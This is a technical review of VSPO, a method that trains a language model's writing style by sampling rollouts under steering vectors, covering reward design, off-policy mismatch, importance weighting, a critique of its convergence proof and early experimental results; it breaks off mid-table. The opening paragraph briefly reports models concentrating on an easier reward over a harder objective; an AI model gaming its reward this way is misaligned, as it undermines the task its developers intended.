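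When one reward is much easier to earn than another, Liu and colleagues recommend a stricter rule that gives the easier reward only if the response also meets the harder objective. They found that changing the weights alone often did not stop a model from concentrating on the easier reward. Under this rule, VSPO would give αβ only for correct answers. Groups with only wrong answers would no longer reinforce mistakes, but they would again provide no training signal.

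### When intensity and behaviour disagree

Rewarding the applied intensity works only to the extent that steering produces the intended behaviour, and steering often fails on individual responses. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) measured how vectors changed a model's preference between answers that matched a behaviour and answers that did not. The average effect was in the intended direction, but 29% to 43% of samples moved the opposite way, depending on the kind of prompt used to build the vector. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, the share was around half.

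VSPO doesn't need every rollout to respond correctly to steering, because training averages over many of them, but failures weaken the signal. If a third of the rollouts move in the wrong direction by as much as the others move in the right one, they cancel out another third, leaving a third of the signal that perfect steering would give. If half of them do this, the signal is zero.

Developers could not detect such a failure from the reward, because the behaviour term averages zero in every group whether the vector works well, badly or not at all. A rising reward curve shows only that the task reward is improving. To find out whether the model is learning the behaviour, developers would have to score the style of some unsteered responses occasionally, which would take far fewer judge calls than scoring every rollout.

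### Why Zhang and colleagues call it self-distillation

In *distillation*, a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. Zhang and colleagues describe VSPO as self-distillation because the teacher is the current model with the vector added, and the student is the same model without it. Each update to the student also changes the teacher, because they share weights. Claude rewrites the examples for the vector, but the student never trains on Claude's text.

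Other forms of self-distillation create the teacher by adding text to the prompt. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the teacher is the same model with an expert demonstration in its prompt. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) introduces self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), in which the teacher's prompt instead includes feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a failed program. VSPO needs neither a demonstration nor written feedback for each question.

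A bigger difference is that SDPO trains on text the student generates, while VSPO trains on text the steered teacher generates. In SDPO, the teacher assigns its own probability to each token in the student's response. If the student gave a token a probability of 20% and the teacher gives it 50%, that token's advantage is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. If the two probabilities are equal, the advantage is zero. In VSPO, every token in a response gets the same advantage, including tokens that the vector did not affect.

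SDPO's token-by-token feedback is therefore more precise. But its teacher can only suggest changes to text the student has already begun. If the student writes a beginner's explanation, the teacher can raise the probability of a more technical word at each point, but the surrounding text remains elementary. VSPO's teacher can write the whole explanation at an expert level.

A steering vector can also be used in the SDPO-like arrangement. In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) add a vector to a frozen copy of the model and use that copy's next-token probabilities to teach the student, which writes its own responses. They build the vector from the activations of correct answers that stay within a length limit, minus those of all the model's other attempts. The method had the highest average accuracy on four mathematics competitions for each of five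 models. For an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the average rose from 67.6% to 71.9%, compared with 70.8% for GRPO. The results show that a steered teacher can be useful without writing the training text, but the experiments tested accuracy and not style, so they don't show which arrangement would teach a style better.

Zhang and colleagues also call the steered rollouts *on-policy*, because the current model writes them, although by the stricter definition they are off-policy.

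### The one-time cost of the teacher

VSPO needs the stronger model only to build the vector. Obtaining 200 pairs takes at least 400 rewrites, plus rejected attempts and calls to score style. Training then uses the same vector throughout.

Reward shaping with a judge has no such limit. With 64 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt, the judge must score 512 responses at every step. Over the 100 steps that Zhang and colleagues used for their reinforcement learning runs, this comes to 51,200 responses. They estimate that all of VSPO's calls to the stronger model cost about as much as the judging for one step. The comparison leaves out generating rollouts and updating the weights, which both methods must do.

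Fewer than 200 pairs may be enough. Zhang and colleagues found that the expertise score rose quickly with the number of pairs and then levelled off. The paper's text places the rapid rise at the first 20 to 50 pairs, but a figure caption places it at the first 100 to 150. Either way, using more than 200 would probably help little for this behaviour.

Extra pairs may still help at higher intensities. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that vectors built from few examples worked best at low intensities. With more examples, performance kept improving as intensity rose, and the text began to deteriorate only at higher intensities. One likely reason is that accidental differences between the pairs average out, leaving less noise for a large intensity to amplify.

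A model can also supply its own examples. Lu and colleagues used 2,048 of the model's own attempts at 512 problems and a program to check the answers, without a stronger model. But their method contrasts good attempts with bad ones, so the model must already produce both. If a model almost never writes in an expert style, the first examples must come from another source, and in VSPO Claude provides them.

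### How much depends on the vector

Zhang and colleagues name the quality of the steering vector as a key limitation. If the vector is weak or points in the wrong direction, the steered rollouts contain little worth learning, and a reward based on intensity cannot correct the direction. Testing the vector before an expensive training run therefore makes sense.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences of individual pairs pointed in similar directions and when the positive and negative examples were clearly separated along the vector. Braun suggests that where these conditions fail, a single straight direction may poorly approximate how the model represents the behaviour.

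*What Can We Actually Steer?*, however, reports that measures of separation predicted steering success poorly. In its experiments, adding examples improved steering even though it reduced the raw distance between the positive and negative averages. The studies may disagree partly because they measured separation differently, since positive and negative examples can still overlap when their averages are far apart if the examples are widely scattered.

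The choice of activations may matter even more. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, compared different sources of activations in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They tested 20 targets, such as mentioning cats, sounding angry or refusing to answer. For each source, they used the same methods for constructing and adding vectors and searched over the same kinds of layers and intensities. A response counted as a success only if it showed the target behaviour and remained readable. The average success rates were as follows:

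| Text from which the activations come | Last token only | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 48% | 33% |
| Instruction, question and answer | 25% | 43% |
| Answer alone | 22% | 20% |

The best source for the steering vector was the activation just before the answer began, when the model had been instructed to produce the behaviour but had seen no example of it. Answers that clearly showed the behaviour were the worst source when used alone. Ye and colleagues conclude that a good steering vector captures what the model is about to do, and that activations recorded after it has acted are less useful.

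Ye and colleagues suggest that vectors built from answers work because a style continues from word to word. Halfway through an angry answer, the model is also preparing to write more angry text, so an average over the answer includes some of the useful signal. To test this, they took the vectors averaged over all tokens (the middle row of the table) and removed the part that matched the "about to act" direction. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model.

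VSPO's vector comes from a question followed by a rewritten answer, so it most resembles the middle row of the table, except that its prompt contains no style instruction. If VSPO averages activations over the tokens, as is common, the vector probably captures some of the useful signal, since expertise runs through a whole response. Activations from just before the answer might still work better. Ye and colleagues got their best results by giving the model an instruction, a few examples and the beginning of an answer, then subtracting the activation for the same question and beginning without the instruction or examples. Compared with subtracting examples that lacked the behaviour, this raised the success of averaged vectors from 60% to 86% in Gemma-2-9B, from 35% to 55% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 58% to 73% in Qwen2.5-7B.

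These figures may not carry over directly to VSPO. They are the best results from a search over many settings, which tends to inflate the results for every source. When the settings were chosen on one set of questions and tested on another, the last token of the instruction and question still did better as a source than averaged answers, by 20 to 29 points. But those questions were simple and about everyday life, whereas VSPO has to steer long explanations without making them less accurate. VSPO also uses many small pushes during training rather than one strong push at the end, so a vector with a modest success rate might slow training without making it fail, as long as its average effect is in the right direction.

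## The mismatch between steered sampling and unsteered learning

When a model trains on steered rollouts, the text is sampled from a different probability distribution than the one being trained. Let q(y | x) be the steered policy, the model's distribution over responses with the vector added, and let π(y | x) be the unsteered policy, as before. The REINFORCE formula assumes that q and π are identical, so the designer of a training method must decide whether to correct for the difference.

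### The two gradients

Suppose the model samples from q and the optimiser updates π with no correction. The average update is

g_uncorrected = average over y from q of A(y) · ∇log π(y | x).

This is the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on steered text, with each response weighted by its advantage A. The model learns to imitate steered responses that scored above their group's average and to avoid those that scored below it.

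The standard correction multiplies each response by its importance weight, w(y) = π(y | x) / q(y | x):

g_corrected = average over y from q of w(y) · A(y) · ∇log π(y | x).

Averaging over q multiplies each response's term by q(y | x), which cancels the denominator of the weight and leaves the sum of π · A · ∇log π over all responses. This sum is the ordinary on-policy gradient. With the full correction, steering therefore changes which responses the estimate uses but not the expected gradient.

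A response might have a probability of 0.01 without steering and 0.20 with it. Among 1,000 unsteered rollouts, it appears about 10 times. Among 1,000 steered rollouts, it appears about 200 times, but each appearance has a weight of 0.01/0.20 = 0.05, so together they count as about 10. The steered estimate is steadier because 200 small contributions vary less from batch to batch than 10 large ones.

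GRPO complicates this slightly because it computes advantages within each group. The table shows GRPO applied to the toy model with one trainable weight. Each group has eight rollouts, and the behaviour earns a reward of 1. The "push" is the sum of weight × advantage × gradient over the group, averaged over many groups.

| Sampling | Correction | Groups with mixed rewards | Average push toward the behaviour |
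|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | None needed | 8% | 0.21 |
| Steered | Full importance weight | 83% | 0.17 |
| Steered | None | 83% | 2.70 |

With the correction, the push is slightly smaller than under unsteered sampling, because GRPO gives an especially large advantage to the only success in a group, and steering makes a success less likely to be the only one. Without the correction, the push is about 13 times as large as under unsteered sampling, so most of the speed that steering could add depends on omitting the correction.

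The full weight is also impractical for long responses, because it is the product of the ratios for all the tokens. For a 500-token response, the weight is about 7 × 10⁻¹² if each token is 5% less likely without steering, and about 4 × 10¹⁰ if each is 5% more likely. The weights average 1 under q, so nearly every response would have almost no effect on the update, and an extremely rare one would dominate it. Practical methods limit the weights, which brings back some of the bias the weights were meant to remove.

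### Why VSPO needs the mismatch

Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, study mismatches that arise by accident, for instance when the generation software uses lower numerical precision than the training software. They split the uncorrected update for each token into two parts. If s is the gradient of the token's log-probability under π, and all averages are over samples from q, then

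average of A · s = (average of A) · (average of s) + covariance of A and s.

The covariance is the learning signal, since it connects particular tokens to higher or lower rewards. Marek and Ryabinin call the other part *drift*, which pulls the model toward the sampling distribution in proportion to the average advantage, regardless of which tokens led to the reward. When sampling is on-policy, the average of s is zero, so there is no drift.

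The toy model drifts even if every response gets a reward of 1 and there is no baseline. With ordinary sampling, the average update is zero. With steering, the behaviour appears 20% of the time, and the average update is 0.20 × 0.99 − 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.19, so the behaviour becomes more likely even though the reward does not favour it.

Drift is a fault when the mismatch is accidental, but VSPO uses it to teach the model the behaviour. All rollouts at the same steering intensity get the same behaviour reward, so that reward has no covariance with the tokens and can act only through drift. The update pulls the model toward text with more of the behaviour at positive intensities and pushes it away from text with less of the behaviour at negative intensities.

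The full importance weight would remove this effect, because a constant reward multiplied by ∇log π averages to zero under π. Apart from side effects of GRPO's normalisation, a fully corrected VSPO would learn nothing from its behaviour reward. The method therefore depends on omitting the weight, and a more exact version could not simply add it.

Relying on drift carries some risk. Each update moves the model toward the sampler, which then moves too. Marek and Ryabinin argue that this feedback loop is why small mismatches can eventually ruin a training run. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with progressively less precise generation software. With a mild loss of precision, uncorrected training stayed stable for 800 steps and did as well as the corrected versions, but it became less stable as the mismatch grew. Zhang and colleagues trained VSPO for only 100 steps, which may be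 too few for such a problem to appear.

Negative advantages pose another risk. In a test on arithmetic puzzles, Marek and Ryabinin found that training on samples from a fixed model was stable only when no reward was negative. Following earlier work, they give the likely reason that a log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep pushing down a response that is already very unlikely. On-policy sampling avoids this because such responses stop appearing. In VSPO, a negative intensity can keep producing text that the unsteered model would rarely write and that the update keeps penalising. Symmetric intensities may therefore be less safe than they look, although clipping and the KL penalty should limit the damage.

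### Whether VSPO is on-policy

On-policy data needs no correction because ∇log π averages zero over it. In the toy example, the average over steered rollouts was 0.19, so by this test they are off-policy. Zhang and colleagues defend calling them on-policy by describing the vector as only a controlled perturbation of the current model.

Researchers who give a model temporary help in its prompt also usually treat the resulting samples as off-policy. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) does so even though the guided and unguided policies share all their parameters. *Adaptive Guidance Accelerates Reinforcement Learning of Reasoning Models* (2025) gives hints only for problems the model has failed to solve, and applies importance weights because the finished model must work without hints.

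The VSPO paper also uses labels inconsistently. One of its comparison methods samples from the current model with an extra instruction in the prompt, which Zhang and colleagues call off-policy. They also warn that too large a contrast between the steered distributions could cause "significant off-policy issues". It seems more accurate to call VSPO off-policy training with a sampler that stays fairly close to the learner, though how close has to be measured.

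### Why clipping misses the mismatch

VSPO leaves the steering vector out of its probability ratio, so the ratio starts at 1 on every batch and GRPO's clipping does not guard against text that is unlikely under the unsteered policy. A token with a probability of 1% without steering and 20% with it starts in the middle of the permitted range, and the first update applies its full advantage.

Clipping has no effect when training takes one step per batch. With several steps, it limits how far the policy moves per batch, but it doesn't measure how unusual the sampled text was for the unsteered policy before training on that batch. The KL penalty doesn't measure this either, because it also leaves out the sampler's probabilities.

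Putting the true sampler in the denominator would make the mismatch visible. *Beacon* (2026), which trains models to reason about images with the help of code, does this for hinted rollouts. The numerator is the token's probability without the hint, and the denominator is its probability with the hint. In a steering version, the token above would start at a ratio of 0.05, and clipping would treat it unevenly:

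- With a positive advantage, it would get 5% of the usual push.
- With a negative advantage, it would get no push, because the ratio is already below 0.8.

If steering lowered a token's probability from 0.6 to 0.2, the token would start at a ratio of 3. Clipping would remove its gradient if its advantage were positive, but the gradient would be three times its usual size if the advantage were negative. The clip range was designed for small changes between updates, so using it for a large mismatch discards much of the signal.

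### ASE's capped weights

ASE keeps the two jobs apart. The usual ratio ρ, with the unsteered policy in both halves, limits how far each update moves the policy, and a separate weight corrects for steering. *Activation-Space Exploration for Visual and Textual Reasoning with RLVR* gives each token the objective

w · min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A), with w = min(c, π_old / q_old).

Here π_old and q_old are the token's unsteered and steered probabilities at the time of sampling, and c is a cap on the weight. The generation software already computes q_old to sample the token. Lambert describes the same approach for mismatches between generation and training software, and reports that the open-source system Open Instruct sets the cap at 2.

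The table shows how a cap of 2 would affect four separate tokens. If the correction were exact, the last column would equal the unsteered probability.

| Unsteered probability | Steered probability | Weight before the cap | Weight after the cap | Steered probability × capped weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 | 2 | 0.40 |
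| 0.30 | 0.01 | 30 | 2 | 0.02 |

The cap changes only the weights of tokens that steering made much less likely, and those tokens then count for too little. A token that steering made more likely keeps its small weight, which still cancels the twentyfold increase in the first row. ASE therefore can't make a model adopt a rare token faster just by sampling it more often. This matters less for ASE than it would for VSPO, because ASE rewards only correct answers and has no behaviour reward that the weight could cancel.

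The correction is incomplete even without the cap, because ASE computes each token's weight separately. Suppose steering raises the probability of opening a solution with a certain substitution from 0.01 to 0.20 and has no effect on the later tokens. The exact correction would give every token in the response a weight of 0.05. ASE gives the opening that weight but gives every later token a weight of 1, so the model gets twenty times as much training on how to continue from that opening. This might help, since the model would learn to finish such solutions before it learns to start them, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the unsteered policy's average reward.

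Token-level weights also don't account for which model finishes the solution. Suppose the steered model reaches a correct answer 80% of the time after a certain first step, but the unsteered model does so only 10% of the time. After another first step, both succeed 40% of the time. The first option looks better in steered rollouts, although the unsteered model would currently do better with the second. Training on the successful continuations could close this gap over time, or the model could learn to begin solutions it cannot complete.

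ASE's update therefore lies between the two gradients. It corrects the choice of each token but trains on contexts and outcomes that the steered model produced. The main experiments vary the steering directions but not the importance weight, so they don't show how much the correction contributes. Importance weighting improved accuracy in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments with hints, which is indirect evidence for the correction.

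*Score centering*, Marek and Ryabinin's remedy, might suit a method like ASE. It subtracts the average of s under the sampler from each token's gradient, which removes the drift and keeps the covariance. In the toy model with a reward of 1 for the behaviour, the centred update averages 0.16, compared with about 0.01 for the update with the full importance weight. Rewarded tokens would keep most of the benefit of extra sampling, and steering alone would not pull the model toward unrewarded ones. Neither ASE nor VSPO uses score centering, and in VSPO it would remove the token-by-token pull toward steered text, which is what teaches the behaviour. Score centering also leaves the contexts uncorrected. Lambert writes that many leading laboratories have quietly reported using it, though for software mismatches, not steering.

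### How likely steered text is under the original model

To support their claim that steered rollouts stay close to the policy, Zhang and colleagues measured the *negative log-likelihood* of different kinds of training text under the original Qwen3-4B. This is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each one. A token with a probability of 90% contributes 0.11 and one with a probability of 10% contributes 2.3, so lower values mean the text is more likely under the model.

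Steered text had a substantially lower value than text from prompting or rewriting, in both the expert and elementary styles. The gap was larger for the expert style, which is further from how the model normally writes. The steered text came only from the largest steering intensity used in training, so the average over all the intensities would probably be even lower.

The style scores suggest that steered text did not score well just because steering changed the style less, at least in the expert setting. There, asking Qwen for an expert style or having it rewrite its own answers sometimes made the text more elementary, so unfamiliar text was not always more expert. The measurements therefore give a good reason to prefer steered samples to prompted or rewritten ones as training text.

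The mismatch depends on the gap between the steered and unsteered log-probabilities, so a high unsteered log-probability alone does not show that it is small. Suppose one text has an average negative log-probability of 0.4 nats per token under the unsteered model and 0.3 under the steered model that wrote it. For another text, written by a different steered model, the averages are 0.8 and 0.78. The first text is more likely per token under the unsteered model, but its gap is five times as large. Over 300 tokens, removing the steering makes the first text about 10 trillion times less likely and the second about 400 times less likely. Predictable or repetitive text can therefore have a high probability under the unsteered model and still be far off-policy.

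Averaging negative log-probability over tokens can also hide a few very unlikely tokens that matter to the answer. If 99 tokens in a 100-token answer each have a probability of 90% and one has a probability of 0.01%, the average is about 0.20, compared with 0.11 if every token were at 90%. The unlikely token could be the one that sets the answer's style or method. Recording the ratio of unsteered to steered probability for each token would be a more direct test. This should be done at every steering intensity and throughout training, since both policies change.

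### Generating under an instruction and then removing it

Steering with an instruction instead of a vector can create the same mismatch. In off-policy textual guidance, a comparison method used by Zhang and colleagues, the model samples text with a style instruction in the prompt, but the training software computes that text's probabilities under the original prompt, without the instruction. As in VSPO, no importance weight corrects for the difference.

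Methods that use hints to find correct answers tend to include the correction. *Do Not Step Into the Same River Twice* (2025) samples extra rollouts with a hint when the model fails a problem, then replaces some of the failed rollouts with the correct ones. It treats the model with the hint as a separate policy and puts that policy's probabilities in the denominator of the importance weight. The same calculation would work for a style instruction, but it would also cancel the extra sampling of the style, as it would in VSPO.

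The style instruction raised expertise much less on MMLU-Pro than on MATH, perhaps partly because of how GRPO centres its advantages. Every rollout in a group has the same instruction, so if the reward depends only on correctness, the correct rollouts push the model toward the shared style about as much as the wrong ones push it away. VSPO avoids this cancellation because its rollouts differ in intensity and its reward increases with intensity. Under GRPO, the cancellation cannot be complete, since expertise on MATH did rise. Marek and Ryabinin offer a possible explanation: the advantages average zero over a group but not after each partial response, so some drift remains.

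VSPO differs from the instruction method in using vectors instead of words, but it also samples a range of intensities within each group and rewards them differently. A closer comparison would give some rollouts in a group an expert instruction, some an elementary instruction and some neither, and reward them according to which they received. If that version still did worse than VSPO, more of VSPO's advantage could be attributed to the vector itself.

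## Does steering provably speed up learning?

Zhang and colleagues try to prove that VSPO can need fewer updates than GRPO with a shaped reward, but their proof doesn't establish a speed-up because it relies on an assumption that fails after at most one update. The proof also analyses a much simpler problem than VSPO itself. VSPO's uncorrected updates don't follow the gradient of the average reward, so standard convergence results don't cover them. A simpler argument for steering toward rare behaviours still holds.

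### A model with K possible responses

The simplified problem is a *bandit*, in which the policy chooses one of K fixed responses and immediately gets a reward. Response i has a task score x(i) and a behaviour score y(i). The *target* is the response with the highest y, with ties broken by the highest x. The combined reward is r(i) = x(i) + αy(i), where α is large enough that the target has the highest combined reward.

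Here is an example with three responses and α = 1:

| Response | x | y | r | Initial probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Plain and correct | 1 | 0 | 1 | 49% |
| Expert and correct (target) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1% |

GRPO draws all G rollouts from the policy π and rewards each with r(i). VSPO draws half of them from a positively steered policy π⁺ and half from a negatively steered policy π⁻. Zhang and colleagues assume that these two halves average to the unsteered policy:

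π(i) = (π⁺(i) + π⁻(i)) / 2.

A VSPO rollout's reward is its own task score plus α times the average behaviour score of its half of the rollouts. The second term is a substitute for the real method's reward for steering intensity.

### The two bounds

The proofs track the ratio qᵢ = π(i)/π(target) for every other response i. If all these ratios shrink to zero, the policy always chooses the target. Under GRPO, each update changes the ratio to

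qᵢ · exp(−η(1 − 1/G)Δᵢ/σ),

where η is the step size, Δᵢ is the target's combined reward minus that of response i, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the policy. The standard deviation can never exceed half the largest gap, Δmax/2. Substituting that worst case and the smallest gap, Δmin, gives Proposition 1. GRPO's average reward is within s of the best possible after

T_GRPO = Δmax / (2η(1 − 1/G)Δmin) · ln(C₀/s)

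updates. C₀ is the sum of each initial ratio times its gap.

Under VSPO, the ratio becomes qᵢ · exp(−ηBᵢ/S). S measures the spread of the rewards, and

Bᵢ = (1 − 1/G)(x(target) − x(i)) + (δₓ + αGδ_y)/(2G) · (c(target) − c(i)).

Here δₓ and δ_y are the average task and behaviour scores in the positive half minus those in the negative half. The *relative contrast* c(i) = (π⁺(i) − π⁻(i))/(2π(i)) measures how steering affects response i. It is 1 if the response appears only in the positive half, −1 if it appears only in the negative half, and 0 if it is equally likely in both. (The paper writes ρ for c, and λ for the constant κ below.)

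If steering meets a condition called *γ-good*, Proposition 2 gives the bound

T_VSPO = κΔmax / (2η√(1 − 1/G) · ((1 − 1/G)Δmin + γ)) · ln(C₀/s).

The constant κ is (D_x + αD_y)/Δmax, where D_x and D_y are the ranges of the two scores, and is always at least 1. A larger γ means that steering helps more, and it lowers VSPO's bound. VSPO's bound is below GRPO's whenever γ > Δmin · min(κ, κ²/4) (Corollary 3).

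In the example, Δmin = 1, Δmax = 2, κ = 1 and C₀ = 49 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 149. With G = 8, η = 0.1 and s = 0.1, GRPO's bound is 84 updates. If γ could be 0.2, VSPO's bound would be 73 updates.

### What γ-good steering means

The condition consists of two inequalities, which must hold at every step and for every response i other than the target:

- (δₓ + αδ_y)/(2G) · (c(target) − c(i)) ≥ γ
- δ_y · (c(target) − c(i)) ≥ 2(y(target) − y(i))

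The first inequality requires the positive half to have a higher average combined reward than the negative half, and steering to favour the target over every alternative. GRPO credits each response with its own behaviour score, whereas VSPO credits it only with its half's average. The second inequality ensures that VSPO's indirect credit separates the target from the alternatives at least as well as direct credit would.

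### Why the condition cannot last

The second inequality is much stricter than it looks, as follows from the paper's own definitions:

1. Lemma 11 of the paper shows that c(i) always lies between −1 and 1, so c(target) − c(i) is at most 2.
2. δ_y is the difference between two averages of y, so it is at most D_y.
3. If i is the response with the lowest y, the right-hand side is 2D_y, because the target has the highest y.
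4. The left-hand side is also at most 2D_y, so the inequality can hold only if both factors are at their maximum.

The contrast must therefore be 1 for the target and −1 for the response with the lowest y. (Both factors could instead be at their negative extremes, but that only swaps the names of the halves.) The target then never appears in the negative half, so its overall probability is π⁺(target)/2, at most 50%. This contradicts Proposition 2's conclusion that the target's probability approaches 100%, so the condition cannot hold until convergence if the responses differ in behaviour at all.

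The requirement that δ_y equal D_y is stricter still, because every response in the positive half must have the highest behaviour score and every response in the negative half the lowest. Since the model gives every response a positive probability, no response can have an intermediate score. The target must also be the only response with its behaviour score. Any other response with that score would also have a contrast of 1, which would make the left-hand side of the first inequality zero and rule out any positive γ.

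Corollary 3 requires γ to be positive, so it applies only when the target is the only response with the behaviour and its probability is exactly 50%. The next update raises that probability, so the condition no longer holds.

A rare behaviour doesn't meet the condition even at the start. In the example, the target has a probability of 1%, so an even split can give it at most 2% in the positive half and 0% in the negative half. Then δ_y is 0.02 and the difference in contrast from the plain correct answer is about 1.01. Their product is 0.02, but the inequality requires 2.

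Zhang and colleagues use the limits on c for a different purpose. They apply them to the first inequality and find that γ is at most κΔmax/G, from which they conclude that steering cannot provide unlimited contrast. They don't apply the same limits to the second inequality. In the example, their cap is 0.25, while Corollary 3 requires γ to be greater than 0.25. (The corollary's threshold is only a convenient sufficient one. Comparing the two bounds directly, any γ above about 0.06 would do.)

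The first inequality also fails late in training. Once the target's probability reaches 99%, its probability under each half must be at least 98%, so the halves are nearly identical and γ can be at most 0.005 in the example. No fixed positive γ can therefore hold all the way to convergence, even when every response has the same behaviour score.

The formula for Bᵢ doesn't depend on the γ-good condition, so a weaker theorem may be possible. If Bᵢ is positive for every alternative, the target gains on all of them in that update. But this alone wouldn't show that the target gains faster than it would under GRPO.

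### Comparing upper bounds

Even if the condition could hold, Corollary 3 would show only that VSPO has a smaller upper bound on the number of updates it needs. A method may need far fewer updates than its upper bound, so a faster method can have a larger bound if the proof behind it is looser.

This happens in the example. GRPO's bound uses a standard deviation of 1, but the initial value is about 0.52. GRPO's first update reduces the ratio of plain correct answers to target answers from 49 to about 41, whereas the bound is based on a fall only to about 45. With the even split of 2% and 0%, and the other responses kept in nearly the same proportions, the paper's formula for VSPO reduces the ratio from 49 to only 48.9. By the theory's equations, GRPO initially reduces this ratio about 80 times as fast as VSPO.

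Proving that one method is faster than another usually requires a lower bound on the other's error. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, object that an earlier claim about entropy regularisation, which rewards a policy for staying random, lacked such a bound. They then prove that the ordinary method's error cannot shrink faster than in proportion to 1/t after t updates, while the regularised version approaches its own optimum exponentially fast. *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) instead compares two methods update by update. It proves that, on a toy problem where its guided method and GRPO start from the same probabilities, the guided method is ahead after every update.

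### Why the theory leaves out missed behaviours

GRPO's large head start in the example is unrealistic. Zhang and colleagues replace the random scores from each group with scores based on averages over all possible groups. The update also divides a response's score by its probability, which cancels the effect of its rarity. Every step therefore strongly reinforces the target, although most real groups would not contain it.

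The target's rarity affects GRPO's bound only through the logarithm of C₀. If the target's initial probability were 0.01% instead of 1%, the bound would rise by about 63%. With real sampling, however, the share of groups containing the target would fall from about 8% to 0.08%. The theory therefore omits most of the problem that steering is supposed to solve, which is that rare targets are seldom sampled.

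Analyzing average updates instead of sampled ones can even reverse which method looks better. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares ordinary policy gradient with *natural* policy gradient, which compensates for the low probability of rare actions. Zhang and colleagues assume this natural update for GRPO, apart from a rescaling of the reward. With exact gradients, which average over all actions, the natural version converges exponentially fast and the ordinary version much more slowly. When the updates use sampled actions, the natural version has a positive probability of settling permanently on a worse action, while the ordinary version still converges to the best one.

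### Steering that makes the target more common

The even split also removes the main reason to steer, which is to sample more target responses. If the two halves average to π, a group contains Gπ(target) target responses on average, the same as without steering, and no response can be more than twice as likely in the positive half as under π.

Real steering need not obey this rule. In the earlier toy model, steering at intensities of 1 and −1 changed the probability of a behaviour from 1% to about 17% and 0.05% respectively, which average about 8.5%. For a behaviour that starts at 90%, the same intensities give about 99% and 31%, which average 65%, so symmetric steering would make it less common.

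This asymmetry comes from the S-shaped curve relating intensity to probability. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives such a curve for the probability of a steered concept in a simplified language model, and finds a mostly similar shape in real ones. But the probability of most individual tokens first rises with intensity and then falls, so strong steering could make a particular target response rarer even while making the general behaviour more common.

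This calculation uses real groups of eight rollouts, the three responses from the example and the ordinary softmax gradient. Under GRPO, the expert response receives a behaviour reward of 1. VSPO draws four rollouts at an intensity of 0.3 and four at −0.3, with α = 1. The "push" on a response is the total advantage of its rollouts in a group, averaged over many groups.

| Sampling | Groups containing the target | Push on the target | Push on the plain correct answer |
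|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, target at 1% | 8% | 0.16 | 3.5 |
| VSPO, target at 2% and 0% | 8% | 0.10 | 3.0 |
| VSPO, target at 20% and 0% | 59% | 0.96 | 2.2 |

In the last row, the other two responses are equally likely within each half. Steering that satisfies the even split does not help here. Steering that raises the target to 20% multiplies the push on the target by about six. The plain correct answer still gets the largest push at first because it is so common, but its lead is much smaller.

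The remaining claim is that a method learns a rare response faster if its rollouts contain it more often. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, support this claim more firmly. They study a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has one correct response. The policy that generates the rollouts can differ from the one being trained, as in VSPO. If the sampling policy always gives the correct response a probability of at least p, the number of updates that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/p. Raising p from 1% to 20% would cut this number by a factor of 20, other things being equal.

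Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also prove nearly matching lower bounds. In the worst case, any method that relies on the same base model and learns only whether final answers are correct needs a number of reward checks that grows roughly as 1/p. They get their best rates from updates without importance weights, so a sampler that differs from the learner need not slow learning in this setting. But these updates reward only correct answers and never penalise wrong ones, which avoids the instability that negative advantages can cause in VSPO. The paper doesn't study steering vectors, so experiments are still needed to show whether a given vector raises p, and for which prompts.

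## What the VSPO experiments found

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, VSPO changed the style of a small model's answers more than any competing method did, and the trained model answered more questions correctly. The style change is large on MMLU-Pro and probably real. The accuracy gains are harder to interpret because the original model scored far below its developer's published figure. The experiments also don't show whether VSPO's results come from the steered rollouts or from its unusual reward.

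### Models, scores and competing methods

Most of the experiments train Qwen3-4B for 100 reinforcement-learning steps and test it, without the steering vector, on MMLU-Pro and on MATH, a set of competition-level mathematics problems. A program extracts and checks each final answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores the style from 0 (most elementary) to 100 (most expert), judging vocabulary, notation, abstraction, size of reasoning steps and teaching tone.

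Zhang and colleagues compare VSPO with six other methods:

- Teacher fine-tuning trains the model on answers that a stronger model wrote in the target style.
- Teacher fine-tuning + GRPO adds 100 steps of GRPO for the task reward.
- SDFT, a self-distillation method, trains the model to answer as it would with a demonstration of the style in its prompt.
- SDPO, in an adapted form, trains the model toward its own best rollouts, chosen for both correctness and style.
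- Reward-shaped GRPO adds the judge's style score to the task reward.
- Text-guided GRPO puts a style instruction in the prompt during sampling and removes it for the update.

### Expertise

Each cell shows accuracy followed by the style score. Higher style scores are better in the expert columns, and lower ones are better in the elementary columns.

| Method | MMLU-Pro, expert | MMLU-Pro, elementary | MATH, expert | MATH, elementary |
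|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.0% / 26.3 | 44.0% / 26.3 | 75.1% / 26.5 | 75.1% / 26.5 |
| Teacher fine-tuning | 66.3% / 45.0 | 64.9% / 21.4 | 74.0% / 43.1 | 73.9% / 22.4 |
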